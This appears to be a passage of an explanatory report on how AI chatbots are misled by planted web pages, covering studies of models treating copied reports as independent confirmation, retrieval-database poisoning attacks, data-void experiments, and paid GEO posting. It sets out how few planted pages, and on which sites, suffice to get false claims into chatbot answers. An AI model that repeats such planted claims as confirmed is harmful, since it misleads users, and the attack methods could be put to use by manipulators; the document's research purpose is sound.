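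Meta AI made a similar mistake when the researchers asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. It attributed the story to the French magazine Le Point, which had never published it; the story came from a video impersonating the magazine. Meta AI said it could find no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph and again at the end. Wack told NPR that such a warning is better than none but may not help a reader who must first scroll through several repetitions of the falsehood.

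The results may also be worse in languages other than English. *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) describes a NewsGuard test of 11 chatbots on ten pro-China falsehoods, using neutral and leading questions. The chatbots repeated the falsehoods 24% of the time in English and 33% in Mandarin. Mistral's chatbot found no credible evidence of the Taiwanese petition when asked in English, but when asked in Mandarin it confirmed the story and cited Xinhua, a Chinese state news agency. So a chatbot that can search in several languages doesn't necessarily do so when it would help.

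The comparison with search engines also covered only written claims. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, recorded 39 major errors in a five-month trial of AI models, many of them about pictures and footage. Most of the models it asked wrongly labelled an AI-generated image of a broken aircraft window as real. Some models corrected their mistakes days later, often citing Full Fact's articles, while others kept repeating them.

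### The companies' replies

Google told NPR that its products had performed well but that it disagreed with the method. It argued that many "failed" responses gave useful context and links, and that the questions were "rare" and unrepresentative of normal use. DuckDuckGo made a similar criticism. Microsoft replied that its answers draw on search results and that it encourages users to check the sources. Bing no longer produces a summary for the questions it had failed, which fixes those cases but doesn't show whether it would do better on similar questions.

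Mistral told NewsGuard that its chatbot relies on vetted websites and blocks untrustworthy ones, though this vetting evidently didn't exclude Xinhua. Anthropic told NPR that it designs Claude to note when claims are disputed or sources conflict. Perplexity advised users to check answers against the cited pages. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and three other companies didn't answer NewsGuard's request for comment on its Mandarin audit.

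Google is probably right that such questions are rare. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) examined 4.3 million conversations from three public collections and found political content in 3.9% of them. That category includes questions about taxes and government services, so questions about foreign propaganda must be a small part of it. But the share ranged from 3.3% to 18.7% between collections, none of which is a representative sample of users.

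A rare question can still affect many people. Zu cites OpenAI's figure of 18 billion ChatGPT messages a week in July 2025. If one message in 100,000 (an invented rate) asked about a foreign propaganda story, that would be 180,000 questions a week, and a 7% failure rate would leave about 12,600 answers that didn't challenge the story. Scammers and sellers also plant pages, and they target much more common questions about shopping and customer support.

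## Whether models count copies as independent confirmation

If a model receives several copies of a false claim together, the claim may look better supported than it is. NewsGuard assumes this in its warnings about the Pravda network. Researchers have tested it by putting reports directly into a model's prompt, which takes the search system out of the experiment.

### What a repeated report is worth

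Suppose that before anyone tests the Osperra filter, the probability that it removes lead is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. A laboratory then reports that it does. If such a report is three times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, it triples the odds to 3 to 4, or about 43%. If two more laboratories run their own tests and agree, the odds triple twice more, to 27 to 4, or about 87%.

If two websites copy the first laboratory's report, the odds should stay at 3 to 4. The websites would have copied the report whether or not the laboratory was right, so the copies add no evidence about the filter. A model that counted each copy as a new test would still arrive at 87%, and with ten copies it would arrive at more than 99.9%.

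Many real reports are neither copies nor fully independent. Two reporters who separately interview the same engineer share the engineer's mistakes but not each other's. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) gives a formula for such cases. Applied to the filter, it implies that three agreeing reports with a correlation of 0.3 between their errors multiply the odds by about 6, compared with 3 for copies and 27 for independent reports, and give a probability of 60%. Treating everything from one source as a single report can therefore understate the evidence.

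In *Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models*, Scholten, Rebholz and Hütter (2024) argue that language models are prone to overcounting. Models learn how often words occur together but don't keep track of where the text came from. The psychologists borrow Ludwig Wittgenstein's image of someone who buys "several copies of the morning newspaper" to make sure a story is true.

Copying is common even without any attempt at manipulation. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) found that 18.9% of 200,000 English-language news articles from 2017 to 2019 had a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the archive and many near-copies were missing from it. Scholten and colleagues cite a much more extreme estimate, that only 33% of online news articles are original.

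Metales and colleagues also classified 150 of the matching pairs. Of these, 52 were news agency stories, 40 were articles shared between publications with the same owner, and 22 were licensed content. Another 27 were false matches caused by standard text such as login pages, but removing such text from the whole sample left the 18.9% figure unchanged. A chatbot that retrieves five articles about a news event may easily have only two or three independent sources.

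### Repetition against authority

Two studies from 2024 found that language models tend to side with the majority when their sources disagree, according to *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026). But a claim made by more sources usually also appears more often in what the model reads, so the model might be responding to the number of sources or just to the repetition. Schuster and colleagues designed an experiment to separate the two explanations.

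The researchers tested 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download, from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families. Each question came with two tables about an invented person, place, product or other entity. The tables conflicted on one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose between answers A and B. They built 7,440 such pairs and showed each in both orders, because models tend to favour one position.

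They recorded the probability of answer A without any sources, then added a source to each table and recorded it again. The source preference is the difference:

source preference = P(A | tables with sources) − P(A | tables without sources)

Suppose a model gives A a probability of 50% when the tables have no sources. If this rises to 65% when table A is attributed to a government agency and table B to a social media user, the model's preference for the agency is 15 percentage points. Subtracting the 50% baseline removes any tendency to pick a particular date or position, leaving the effect of the sources.

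All the sources were invented, so the models couldn't rely on reputations learned in training. Overall, they favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals (named people and social media accounts). Eleven of the 13 models ranked both government agencies and newspapers above both kinds of individual.

Repetition overturned this ranking. The researchers set a government agency against social media users and measured how far the source preference moved when the users' side gained support:

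- When two users each had their own copy of the same table, the preference moved by an average of 33.9 points, and all 13 models favoured the users' claim.
- When a single table named both users, it moved by only 6.2 points, and the models stayed with the agency.
- When one user's table appeared twice, it moved by 30.0 points, and all 13 models again favoured the user's claim.

The models responded nearly five times as strongly to the repeated table, even though two users are better evidence than one user quoted twice. Most of their apparent deference to a majority was therefore repetition bias, a tendency to favour a claim because it appears more often in the text, regardless of who makes it.

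Repetition also sways people. In experiments going back to 1977, which Schuster and colleagues cite, people rated a statement as more accurate if they had encountered it once before. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect, and it can outweigh what people know about the source's credibility. A chatbot with repetition bias may pass on an error that its users are already inclined to make.

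The original ranking was weak in some models. Gemma-3-4B preferred the agency to the social media user by only 3.4 points, so a small effect of repetition would have reversed its choice. The actual effect on that model was 33.2 points, about ten times what a reversal required.

The experiment was also very different from a chatbot search. The repeated tables matched word for word, both claims were equally plausible, and the models had to pick an answer without first writing out any reasoning. All 13 models are now much less capable than the best available.

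### Instructions and retraining

Schuster and colleagues instructed the models to assess the credibility of the sources and not to let simple repetition influence the choice. Answers moved slightly back toward the more credible source, but in most cases not enough to restore the original ranking.

Retraining worked better. The researchers trained a version of Gemma-3-4B to give the same answer when one table appeared twice as the original model had given when each table appeared once. Another part of the training, weighted at 20%, kept its answers the same where nothing was repeated. They used newspapers and named people for training, then tested the model on government agencies and social media users.

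They combined the retraining with a prompt about credibility. When an agency's table competed with a repeated table that had no source, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.6. Against a repeated social media table, it fell by 78.3%. The combination also weakened the model's original preference for the agency over an unsourced table, from 29.6 points to 21.5.

The result comes from one small model, and it doesn't show what retraining would achieve without the prompt. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that deleting duplicate tables would have worked in their experiment too. They retrained the model because duplicates are much harder to find in real search results.

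### One report, three copies and three wordings

In a test closer to news reading, Metales and colleagues asked four models whether a claim about an invented person was true, and varied the number and wording of the news reports that supported it. Each report carried the name of a different invented outlet. The table gives the share of 80 false claims that each model accepted.

| Model | One report | Three copies | Ten copies | Three wordings |
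|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 44% | 34% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 50% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 85% | 100% |

Llama 3.2 and phi4, the two small models, clearly treated copies as confirmation. Going from one report to three copies changed 52 of Llama's 80 answers from "false" to "true" and 55 of phi4's, and changed none from "true" to "false" for either model. The smaller rises for the two Gemini models could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted nearly every claim after a single report, so its acceptance rate had little room to rise.

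The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, since they had no way to tell them from the false ones. The experiment therefore measures how much evidence a model needs before it accepts a claim, and is a weak test of how well it detects lies. The results also don't depend on forcing a true-or-false answer. When "Unsure" was an option, phi4 accepted 33% of the false claims after one report and 96% after three copies, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate rose from 11% to 59%.

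Both small models accepted fewer claims with ten copies than with three, and prompt length doesn't explain the drop for phi4. The effect of going from one report to three is therefore a poor guide to what hundreds of planted pages would do on the live web.

Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted every claim that came in three different wordings, and significantly fewer of those that came in three identical copies. Different wording can mean that three reporters did their own work, but it is weak evidence of that because anyone with a language model can reword an article in seconds.

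The outlets' names also mattered. When all three copies came from the same outlet, phi4 accepted 62% of the claims and Llama 3.2 accepted none. Llama's result seems to conflict with *Whose Facts Win?*, in which the same model changed its choice when one user's table appeared twice. The results probably differ because the model had to choose between two conflicting tables in that experiment, but could reject the claim in this one. Repetition may sway a forced choice without being enough to make a model accept a claim.

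### Telling a model that the reports are copies

Metales and colleagues then added a note that all the reports were reprints of one wire story and counted as one source. None of the four models followed the note correctly, which would have meant accepting about as many claims as they did after a single report.

With three copies, the note did not significantly change the share of claims the small models accepted, which was 74% for Llama 3.2 and 82% for phi4. Gemini 2.5 Flash's acceptance rate fell to 79% with three copies and 20% with ten. Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell to zero, compared with 64% after one report. It also rejected the true claims, apparently because it treated the note as a warning that the story was false.

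The true-or-false format may cause much of this overreaction. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could also answer "Unsure", it did so for 89% of the claims after one report and for all of them after copies with the note. It therefore treated labelled copies almost the same as a single report.

When the researchers described three differently worded reports as rewrites of one story, Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance fell from 100% to 36%. If those reports had been independent, the wrong label would have made the model doubt a well-supported claim. Labelling copies as independent did not significantly raise acceptance in any model.

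The researchers also tried a plain table that listed each report's outlet and original source, with no instruction about how to use it. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 1% of the claims, Flash 49%, Llama 3.2 42% and phi4 88%. Three of the four models therefore made some use of information about where reports came from, which ordinary search results rarely provide so clearly.

### Newer models

Tests from October and November 2026 suggest that the best recent models can weigh copies correctly when the prompt makes clear which reports share a source.

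Shao and colleagues gave four models 2,976 small problems about a hidden yes-or-no fact. Each problem contained six reports, three from each of two sources, and each report had a 65% chance of being right. The prompt specified which reports shared a source and how strongly their errors were correlated, so the researchers could calculate the exact probability that a perfect reasoner would give.

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within a tenth of a percentage point of that probability in all but three of their 5,952 answers. Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model, overcounted agreeing reports, giving three of them the weight of nearly three when they were worth exactly one. GPT-6 Luna undercounted them and often just repeated the starting probability. Haiku and Luna ran with reasoning switched off, so their errors may be due to that, their size, or both.

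In the same study, Shao and colleagues told the models to count only the earliest report from each source. This rule is correct for exact copies but discards evidence when reports with the same source label have independent errors. In those cases, it added 0.044 to the expected squared error of Opus and Sol, on top of the 0.133 that remains even for a perfect reasoner. The rule helped Haiku when the extra reports added no information. Adding such a rule to every model may therefore make the best ones less accurate.

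In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) tested 13 models on short scenarios in which witnesses disagree. They first repeated one report, then had another speaker pass on the same record, and finally gave that speaker a separate record. The table shows, in percentage points, how much each step changed the models' choices.

| Model | Repeating the report | Adding a speaker with the same record | Giving that speaker a separate record |
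|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 75.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −23.0 | −1.3 | 42.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.3 | 9.7 | 27.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | −2.7 | 6.7 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.0 | 5.7 | 58.7 |

All five models responded most strongly to a separate record, as they should. Repetition also noticeably swayed Claude Opus 4.7, while GPT-6 Sol moved the opposite way, perhaps because it counted repetition against the claim. But a model's response can depend on how the evidence is arranged. In another part of the study, GPT-6 Sol's choices changed by only 0.7 points when two reports came from separate records rather than the same one.

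Both of these tests use artificial scenarios. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) instead uses passages from published medical papers, several of which may describe the same clinical trial. In one case, the model received the results of STRIVE, a trial of the migraine drug erenumab, and then either a later analysis of STRIVE or the results of a separate trial, ARISE.

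When the researchers asked GPT-5.5 which of the two papers was independent, it answered correctly in all ten attempts. But when asked in a fresh session to combine the evidence, it marked the later STRIVE analysis as independent corroboration in all five attempts. The same happened with papers on asthma and kidney disease. On each of two further topics, telling the model to group the papers by trial reduced the error from four attempts in five to none.

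This evidence comes from three topics for the error and two for the remedy, since repeated attempts at one question don't add new cases. Still, it suggests that a capable model can identify a shared source when asked but overlook it when weighing the evidence. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found a similar gap on some logic problems. Models that had correctly rejected a suggested answer when asked to check it still adopted it 93% to 100% of the time when solving those problems.

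None of these studies covers Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, and none tests Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol on ordinary web pages where nothing indicates which are copies. Those two models' near-perfect scores show that they can do the calculation once they have the facts. It is still unknown whether they would notice that four product pages come from one press release.

### Showing one report per chain

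A system can also remove copies before the model reads them. Metales and colleagues tested this for a model that keeps learning from the news, not for a search-augmented chatbot. Software linked copies of the same report into a chain and showed only the earliest report from each chain to a second model, which decided whether the first model should learn each claim.

In a simulated news stream, each copied lie had one original report and ten copies. Showing models only one report from each chain of copies reduced the share of these lies they accepted by 10 to 24 percentage points, depending on the model. It also reduced the share of true claims they accepted, by at most 4.2 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved least because it accepted most claims after one report, so removing copies couldn't help much.

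The researchers then inserted claims into 15,084 real news articles and ran the software on them, with phi4 and Llama 3.2 making the decisions. The table gives the share of lies accepted.

| How the lie spread | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per chain | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, one per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim or near-verbatim copies | 57% | 9% | 56% | 7% |
| Rewrites by a language model | 67% | 14% | 62% | 9% |
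| Rewrites with invented details | 67% | 34% | 62% | 25% |
| Two colluding sources | 62% | 61% | 30% | 30% |

The first row makes the method look better than it is, because the researchers had used the same text-matching software to find those copies. The rewrites don't have this problem, and the reduction is just as large for them.

phi4 also accepted 2.4 points fewer true claims, and Llama 3.2 accepted 10 points fewer, because repetition had been persuading it of true claims as well as false ones. Simply counting reports would be much worse. In the simulation, a rule that accepted any claim with three reports accepted every copied lie and only a quarter of the true claims.

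### Why rewording defeats text matching

To find copies, the software normally lists every run of five consecutive words in each article, then divides the number of runs that two articles share by the number that appear in either. It links articles that score about 0.6 or more. If a newspaper cuts the first line and the last third of an agency story, most of the remaining runs still match. The software caught 92% of reprints edited this way.

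Rewording breaks nearly all the runs of shared words. "The Osperra removes 97% of lead from tap water" and "Lead in tap water falls by 97% with an Osperra" make the same claim but share no run of five words. Metales and colleagues had three language models each rewrite 200 articles while keeping every fact, name and number. The software linked none of the 600 rewrites to their originals.

This gap is serious because reworded copies may influence models especially strongly. Krishna and colleagues cite GroupQA, a test in which paraphrased repetition could influence models more than documents that offered distinct support.

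Metales and colleagues therefore added a test based on names, numbers and quotations, which a rewrite usually keeps. It measures the share of these in the later article that don't appear in the earlier one. Independent reporting tends to add a witness or a new figure, so the test treats a share below 40% as a sign of copying. It caught 91% of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged one of 100 pairs of independent reports.

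An attacker can weaken this test by adding false details. When the researchers told phi4 to invent some names and figures, the share it caught fell to 74%. The test also identified only 17% of pairs of news articles that drew on the same source, such as an agency story or a press release. Journalists often add their own material, which makes an article look independent even if its main claim isn't.

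The more copies a story has, the more likely it is that at least one will go undetected and look like a second source to the model. If each of ten rewrites independently had a 9% chance of going undetected, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.91^10, or 61%. In practice, the undetected rewrites clustered in certain stories, so only three of 20 sets of ten rewrites contained any. When the rewrites included invented details, ten sets did.

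### Why collusion remains unsolved

Two outlets can also agree on a lie and write separate articles. Neither copies the other, so the software has no chain of copying to detect. Showing one report per chain made almost no difference to such claims in the test with real articles.

Better methods of comparing the texts can't solve the problem in general. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) proves that no fixed rule can always be right if it uses only what the reports claim. Suppose two reports agree that the Osperra removes lead. With the odds used earlier, the right probability is 69% if the reports are independent and 43% if one copies the other. A rule that receives the same two reports in both cases must give the same answer, so it will be wrong in at least one. The midpoint, 56%, is 13 points off in both.

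To judge whether reports are independent, Metales and colleagues suggest checking agency credits, who owns the outlets, when each article appeared and whether the articles share mistakes. Two glowing reviews that appear within an hour on sites with the same owner should count for less than two that appear months apart on unrelated sites. But colluders can publish through outlets with different owners and stagger their articles, and a filter strict enough to catch them would also discard real confirmation from two newspapers that investigated the same story.

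## How many planted pages it takes, and where they must be

The tests of repetition put false reports directly into a model's prompt. On the live web, a planted page can influence a chatbot only if a search finds it. Two studies from 2026 published harmless made-up claims, asked chatbots about them, and measured how often the planted pages got into the answers. Both found that a single page can be enough if nobody else has written about the subject and the page is on a site that chatbots' searches reach.

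### Laboratory estimates

Researchers first studied planted text in closed systems. They added false texts to a database and connected it to a language model that answered from whatever a search of the database returned. Engineers call this method of answering retrieval-augmented generation, and chatbots that search the web use a version of it.

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) took 100 questions from each of three standard collections and chose a wrong answer to each question. For every question, they added five false texts to a database of 2.7 million to 8.8 million genuine ones. The models then gave the chosen wrong answer about 90% of the time.

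Planting five texts among millions worked because the model read only the five texts that the search ranked highest, and the planted ones took nearly all of those places. When the system retrieved more than five, genuine texts got in and the attack succeeded less often. A year later, *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reduced the number of planted texts to one per question.

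These attacks weaken under more realistic conditions. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, ran them on standard databases and on versions with many extra texts that gave the correct answer. The success rate of the PoisonedRAG attack fell from 62% to 11% on one set of questions and from 81% to 20% on another. The better of two versions of the single-text attack weakened less, but its success rate still fell from 88% to 50% and from 99% to 47%. The questions stayed the same, so this is good evidence that existing coverage protects an answer.

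A bigger database also makes planted text a little less effective. In *SilentRetrieval* (2026), a planted text reached the top ten results for 86% of questions when the database held 100,000 passages, and for 74% when it held 21 million. The attack's success rate in changing answers fell more, by 18 percentage points, perhaps because genuine passages weakened the planted text's effect even when the search returned both.

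Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, added two steps common in commercial systems. They cut documents into short passages before searching them and used a second program to rerank the results. Many older attacks lost much of their effect, largely because the cuts separated parts of the planted text that worked only together. A newer attack that they designed around these steps did much better, so the steps are not a lasting defence.

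In all these experiments, the researchers put the planted text straight into the database. Someone who publishes on the web can't do that, and the laboratory rates don't account for the chance that no search finds the page.

### One page in each of 56 data voids

Guerra and colleagues invented 56 harmless claims, covering all five types of data void, and published one web page about each. One page claimed that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were always red, and credited the explanation to a fictional Professor Benji Nato. Invented details like these served as markers. The team also had to get the pages found.

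Twenty-five days after publication, the researchers collected answers from ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. They asked each chatbot about every claim in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone, which gave 504 answers. They counted an answer as a success if it cited the page, used its content or listed it as a source.

The planted page appeared in 156 answers, or 31%. The rate depended heavily on the website.

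| Where the page was | Pages | Gemini | ChatGPT | Sonar Pro | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An established website | 20 | 78% | 38% | 52% | 56% |
| New websites that the researchers reported to Google | 21 | 14% | 43% | 30% | 29% |
| New websites left for search engines to find | 15 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Without the pages in the last row, the overall rate rises to 42.3%. The rate for those pages was zero, probably because the search systems had not found them, whereas Google had indexed the others within two days. A page can therefore be public for weeks, on a subject nobody else has covered, and still have no effect on these chatbots.

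The 31% therefore depends on how the researchers divided the pages among the three groups (20, 21 and 15), and is not a general estimate of how often such attacks succeed. If they had put every page on the established site, they might have reported a figure closer to 56%.

The chatbots differed little overall, at 33% for Gemini and 30% for each of the others, but the table suggests that the type of site affected them differently. Gemini was more than five times as likely to show a page from the established website as one from the new sites, while ChatGPT was about equally likely to show either. The main statistical analysis couldn't detect this difference because it assumed that a site's visibility had the same effect on all three chatbots. The pages in the first row all came from one website, so another established site might give a different result.

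### Breaking news and conspiracy questions

Pages about breaking news appeared in 49% of answers and pages about conspiracies in 19%. The other three types appeared in between 27% and 33%. The difference between breaking news and conspiracies remained after the researchers accounted for visibility and the other factors. They suggest that search systems favour recent pages and that a loaded question may make a chatbot more careful, but they didn't test either explanation.

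For ethical reasons, the breaking-news pages were mostly about trade shows, conferences and funding announcements. Reporters had no reason to check the colour of small aircraft in Singapore, so no other coverage appeared. After an attack or a disaster, reliable coverage may arrive within hours. The researchers also attached an absurd claim to a heavily covered story, the Epstein case, and that page appeared in only one of nine answers. This fits the idea that existing coverage protects an answer, but a single page is very little evidence.

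Results also varied greatly within each type. One page, which claimed that green jackets at an AI summit in New Delhi were coordinated political branding, appeared in all nine answers. Another page on the same established website, about phones returning to infrared file transfer, appeared in none. About 37% of the variation that the measured factors left unexplained came from differences between individual voids. Someone who plants a single page can't be confident it will work.

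How the page was written made no large difference. The researchers gave 46 pages a set of features that their own earlier test had linked to retrieval or citation, and left those features out of the other ten. They could rule out an effect that doubled or halved the odds of success, but not a smaller one. This casts doubt on GEO services that promise results from rewriting a page, at least on subjects with no other coverage.

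### What the user can do about it

Asking sceptically didn't help much either. The page appeared in 28% of answers to sceptical questions, 31% to neutral ones and 34% to excited ones, but these differences could be due to chance. When the researchers added two phrases from the page to the neutral question, the rate rose from 31% to 39%. People who have picked up more of a false story's wording may therefore be more likely to have a chatbot repeat the story to them.

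Of the 149 answers that cited or used a planted page, only 40 (26.8%) included a warning, such as a remark that no official source confirmed the claim. Warnings appeared in 41% of these answers when the question was sceptical and 16% when it was neutral, so it is worth asking sceptically, even though the planted page appears almost as often.

The experiment assumes that somebody has already persuaded the user to ask about the planted subject. It also used free versions of the chatbots, and newer models may give more warnings. But even a perfect model can't compare a claim with other sources if there are none, so it could only report that it had found a single unconfirmed page.

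### Which sites chatbots cite, and who can post there

Liu and colleagues first measured which websites AI search services already cite, then published on some of those sites. In March 2026 they put 120 questions to ten services: ChatGPT, Google's AI search, Grok, Perplexity and six Chinese ones. The answers contained 17,211 citations to 6,356 websites. Grok averaged 52 citations per question and supplied 36% of the total, so the combined figures describe Grok more than any other service.

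Some chatbots rely on a few sites much more than others do. The 20 most cited websites received 71% of the citations from Wenxin, which is run by the Chinese search company Baidu, but only about 21% of those from DeepSeek. Several companies' chatbots also favour the companies' own websites. Baidu's websites received 24% of Wenxin's citations, almost 14 times their share on the other services. ByteDance's chatbot, Doubao, favoured ByteDance's websites to a similar degree.

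On average, members of the public could post on eight of a service's ten most cited sites and 13 of its top 20. The researchers tried to open accounts and publish on 22 frequently or widely cited sites. Fifteen had low or moderate barriers to both steps, and 18 either reviewed posts within minutes or had no visible review.

These figures count websites, not pages. They show that a citation to a familiar website is weak evidence that anyone checked the page. Many of the citations may still lead to material by known authors, because a video site that anyone can post to also carries broadcasters' reports.

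Influencing several chatbots is also harder because they draw on different sites, and a post that one cites may never reach the others. Two services typically shared only about seven of the 20 sites each used most, and the overlap was generally smaller between Chinese and English services.

### An invented concept, a product and an old argument

In April 2026, Liu and colleagues published 27 posts, all containing markers, on nine websites that the services favoured. The posts covered an invented engineering concept called the Cactus Gravity Protocol, an invented keyboard, and the familiar question of whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years. The researchers then asked all ten services about these topics for a week.

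| Topic | Services that cited a post | Answers citing a post | Answers repeating a marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented engineering concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| AI and junior programmers | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

The percentages count only services that cited a post on the topic at least once, starting from the day of each service's first citation, which makes the last two topics look stronger than they were. Of the 1,004 answers collected over the whole week, 129 cited a post about the concept, 31 cited one about the keyboard and 16 cited one about programmers. If each topic accounted for about a third of the answers, the rates were roughly 39%, 9% and 5%.

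People have argued about programmers' jobs for years, so the new posts had to compete with many others. The low rate for that topic suggests that existing coverage protects against planted pages on the live web as well as in the laboratory. But the keyboard was as new as the engineering concept, and its rate was nearly as low as the one for programmers' jobs. Questions about what to buy call for comparisons, which may have brought in pages about real keyboards. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the topics differed in novelty, competition and the kind of question asked, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of coverage.

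They repeated the test with ten more inventions, including a snack shop, a toy and a bookstore, each with a single post on three websites. Nine of the ten were cited by at least one service. The exception was a scented storage box whose name the services apparently mistook for something else. DeepSeek cited none of the ten. Of the 2,100 answers, 32.4% cited a post and 28.8% repeated a marker.

This is close to the 31% in the other experiment, but the agreement is partly a coincidence. Liu and colleagues published three posts per topic, all on sites the services already tended to use, and tested more services. Still, the two groups worked separately and both found that ordinary publishing often gets a made-up claim into answers, so it's unlikely that either result comes from a peculiarity of the method.

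### Twenty posts on one site, forty on another

Where posts were published could matter more than how many there were. For each of five little-visited travel destinations, Liu and colleagues published one article on a site that the services often cited and a similar article on one that they rarely or never cited. The article on the often-cited site appeared in an answer first every time. The researchers then added posts to the other sites to try to get one into an answer. The most successful of these sites needed 20 posts. On a blog the researchers hosted themselves, 40 posts drew no citation within a week.

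There were only five pairs of articles, and the two articles about each destination made conflicting claims, so the experiment doesn't show that one post on a good site is worth 20 elsewhere. The blog may also have been too new. But the result is consistent with the 15 invisible pages in the data-void experiment. Copies add nothing if the search systems don't visit the site or if they rank it too low.

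In a separate test, the researchers invented six pieces of futuristic equipment, such as a power backpack and a targeting helmet, and published a different number of posts about each on the same favoured site. They then asked all ten services five questions about each item.

| Posts about the item | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations to those posts | 24 | 61 | 65 | 80 | 98 | 128 |

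Twenty posts drew 5.3 times as many citations as one, so the average per post fell from 24 to 6.4. More than a third of the total increase came from adding the second post.

This design can't prove that the extra posts caused the extra citations, because it tested each number of posts on a different item. The item with 20 posts was a brain implant chip, which may have drawn more citations for another reason, such as a name that was easier to search for. In the test with ten inventions, every topic had three posts, yet the number of answers citing them ranged from zero to 122 out of 210. The posts about the six items also went up at different times, so some had longer to enter the search indexes.

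Chance alone is unlikely to explain the pattern, however. If the number of posts made no difference and nothing else rose along with it, six items would line up in perfect order only once in 720 tries. The number of posts probably has some effect, but the size of that effect is unknown. To measure it, researchers could randomly assign several items to each number of posts and publish everything on the same day.

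The citation count also exaggerates what users would notice, because one answer that links to four posts about the same item adds four citations. Twenty posts may have produced longer lists of links without changing many more answers. The pattern didn't hold for every service. Grok's citations rose at each step, Google's AI search cited posts only about the items with the fewest posts, and ChatGPT and Qwen never cited any.

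### After the posts are gone

Liu and colleagues also tested the effect of removing false pages. They deleted the 27 posts after 11 days and kept questioning the chatbots for four more days. Citations fell but did not stop, and Doubao continued to cite the deleted posts about the Cactus Gravity Protocol until the end of the test, probably because it relied on stored copies or an outdated index.

During those few days, a user who clicked the link would presumably have found no page to check. Four days is too short to show how long a deleted claim can survive, but it does show that a website that promptly removes a false post can't count on chatbots to drop the claim the same day.

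### What $14 bought

Companies sell this kind of publishing, so it doesn't require any expertise. Liu and colleagues made up an imaging technique, checked that no AI service or major search engine had information about it, and paid one GEO seller $14 to promote it. Within 28 minutes of the payment, the seller had published 13 posts on five websites, four of which the AI services favoured. An hour after that, Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated some of the invented terms.

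The researchers confirmed the posts and the citation themselves rather than relying on the seller's word. But they made only one purchase, on one topic, and checked one chatbot, so we can't tell how often such services deliver. The topic was also about as easy as possible, since no other page mentioned the technique. Getting cited there for $14 is a much smaller achievement than changing the answer to a question that many sources already cover. We also don't know whether the seller needed all 13 posts, because Doubao cited one of them and the researchers didn't try buying just one.

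Liu and colleagues could delete their own posts from the other tests when the research ended, but the paid posts were on the seller's accounts, so they could only ask for those to be removed.

### Flooding or gaps

These results suggest that gaps in coverage matter more than the number of planted pages. When a subject had no other coverage, one page was often enough, so a claim can reach an answer without thousands of copies. When a subject already had coverage, several posts on well-chosen sites had little effect. The laboratory work also supports this, since adding correct texts to a database protected answers even though the false texts were still there.

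Even when no one else had written about an item, a single page didn't always appear in the chatbot's answers. A page on an established website appeared in 56% of answers, and one on a new website in at most 29%. A second or third copy might be picked up when the first one isn't, which would explain why citations rose with more copies even for these items. A few copies seem to provide much of the benefit.

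The location of the copies matters at least as much as their number. A propagandist who publishes a million pages on websites that chatbots ignore may achieve less than one who places a few on sites they already cite. The Pravda network's output is therefore a poor measure of its influence. Reposts by other websites matter more than their small number suggests, because they can put a claim on a site that chatbots use. But audits have also found chatbots citing the network's own sites, so the failure of 40 posts on a new blog doesn't show that the network's pages would fail too.

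Neither experiment settles the dispute. Guerra and colleagues never published more than one page per claim, and they left out subjects with plenty of reliable coverage because they couldn't compare different topics fairly. Liu and colleagues varied the number of posts on a favoured site, but they used a different topic for each number. They added posts on the same topic only on sites that the services rarely or never cited. Nobody has yet varied the numbers of both false and accurate pages about a single invented claim on the live web. Such a test would be cheap but hard to run ethically, because the researchers would have to publish falsehoods about a subject that people look up.

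### Being cited is not being believed

Both experiments measured whether a planted page got into an answer, not whether anyone believed it. A citation is weak evidence even that the chatbot adopted the page's claims. Perplexity cited posts about the Cactus Gravity Protocol in 13 of 35 answers but never repeated one of their markers. For the keyboard, 31 answers cited a post but only four repeated a marker. In the test with ten inventions, though, nearly as many answers contained a marker as a citation, so a chatbot that cites a planted page will sometimes repeat its details too.

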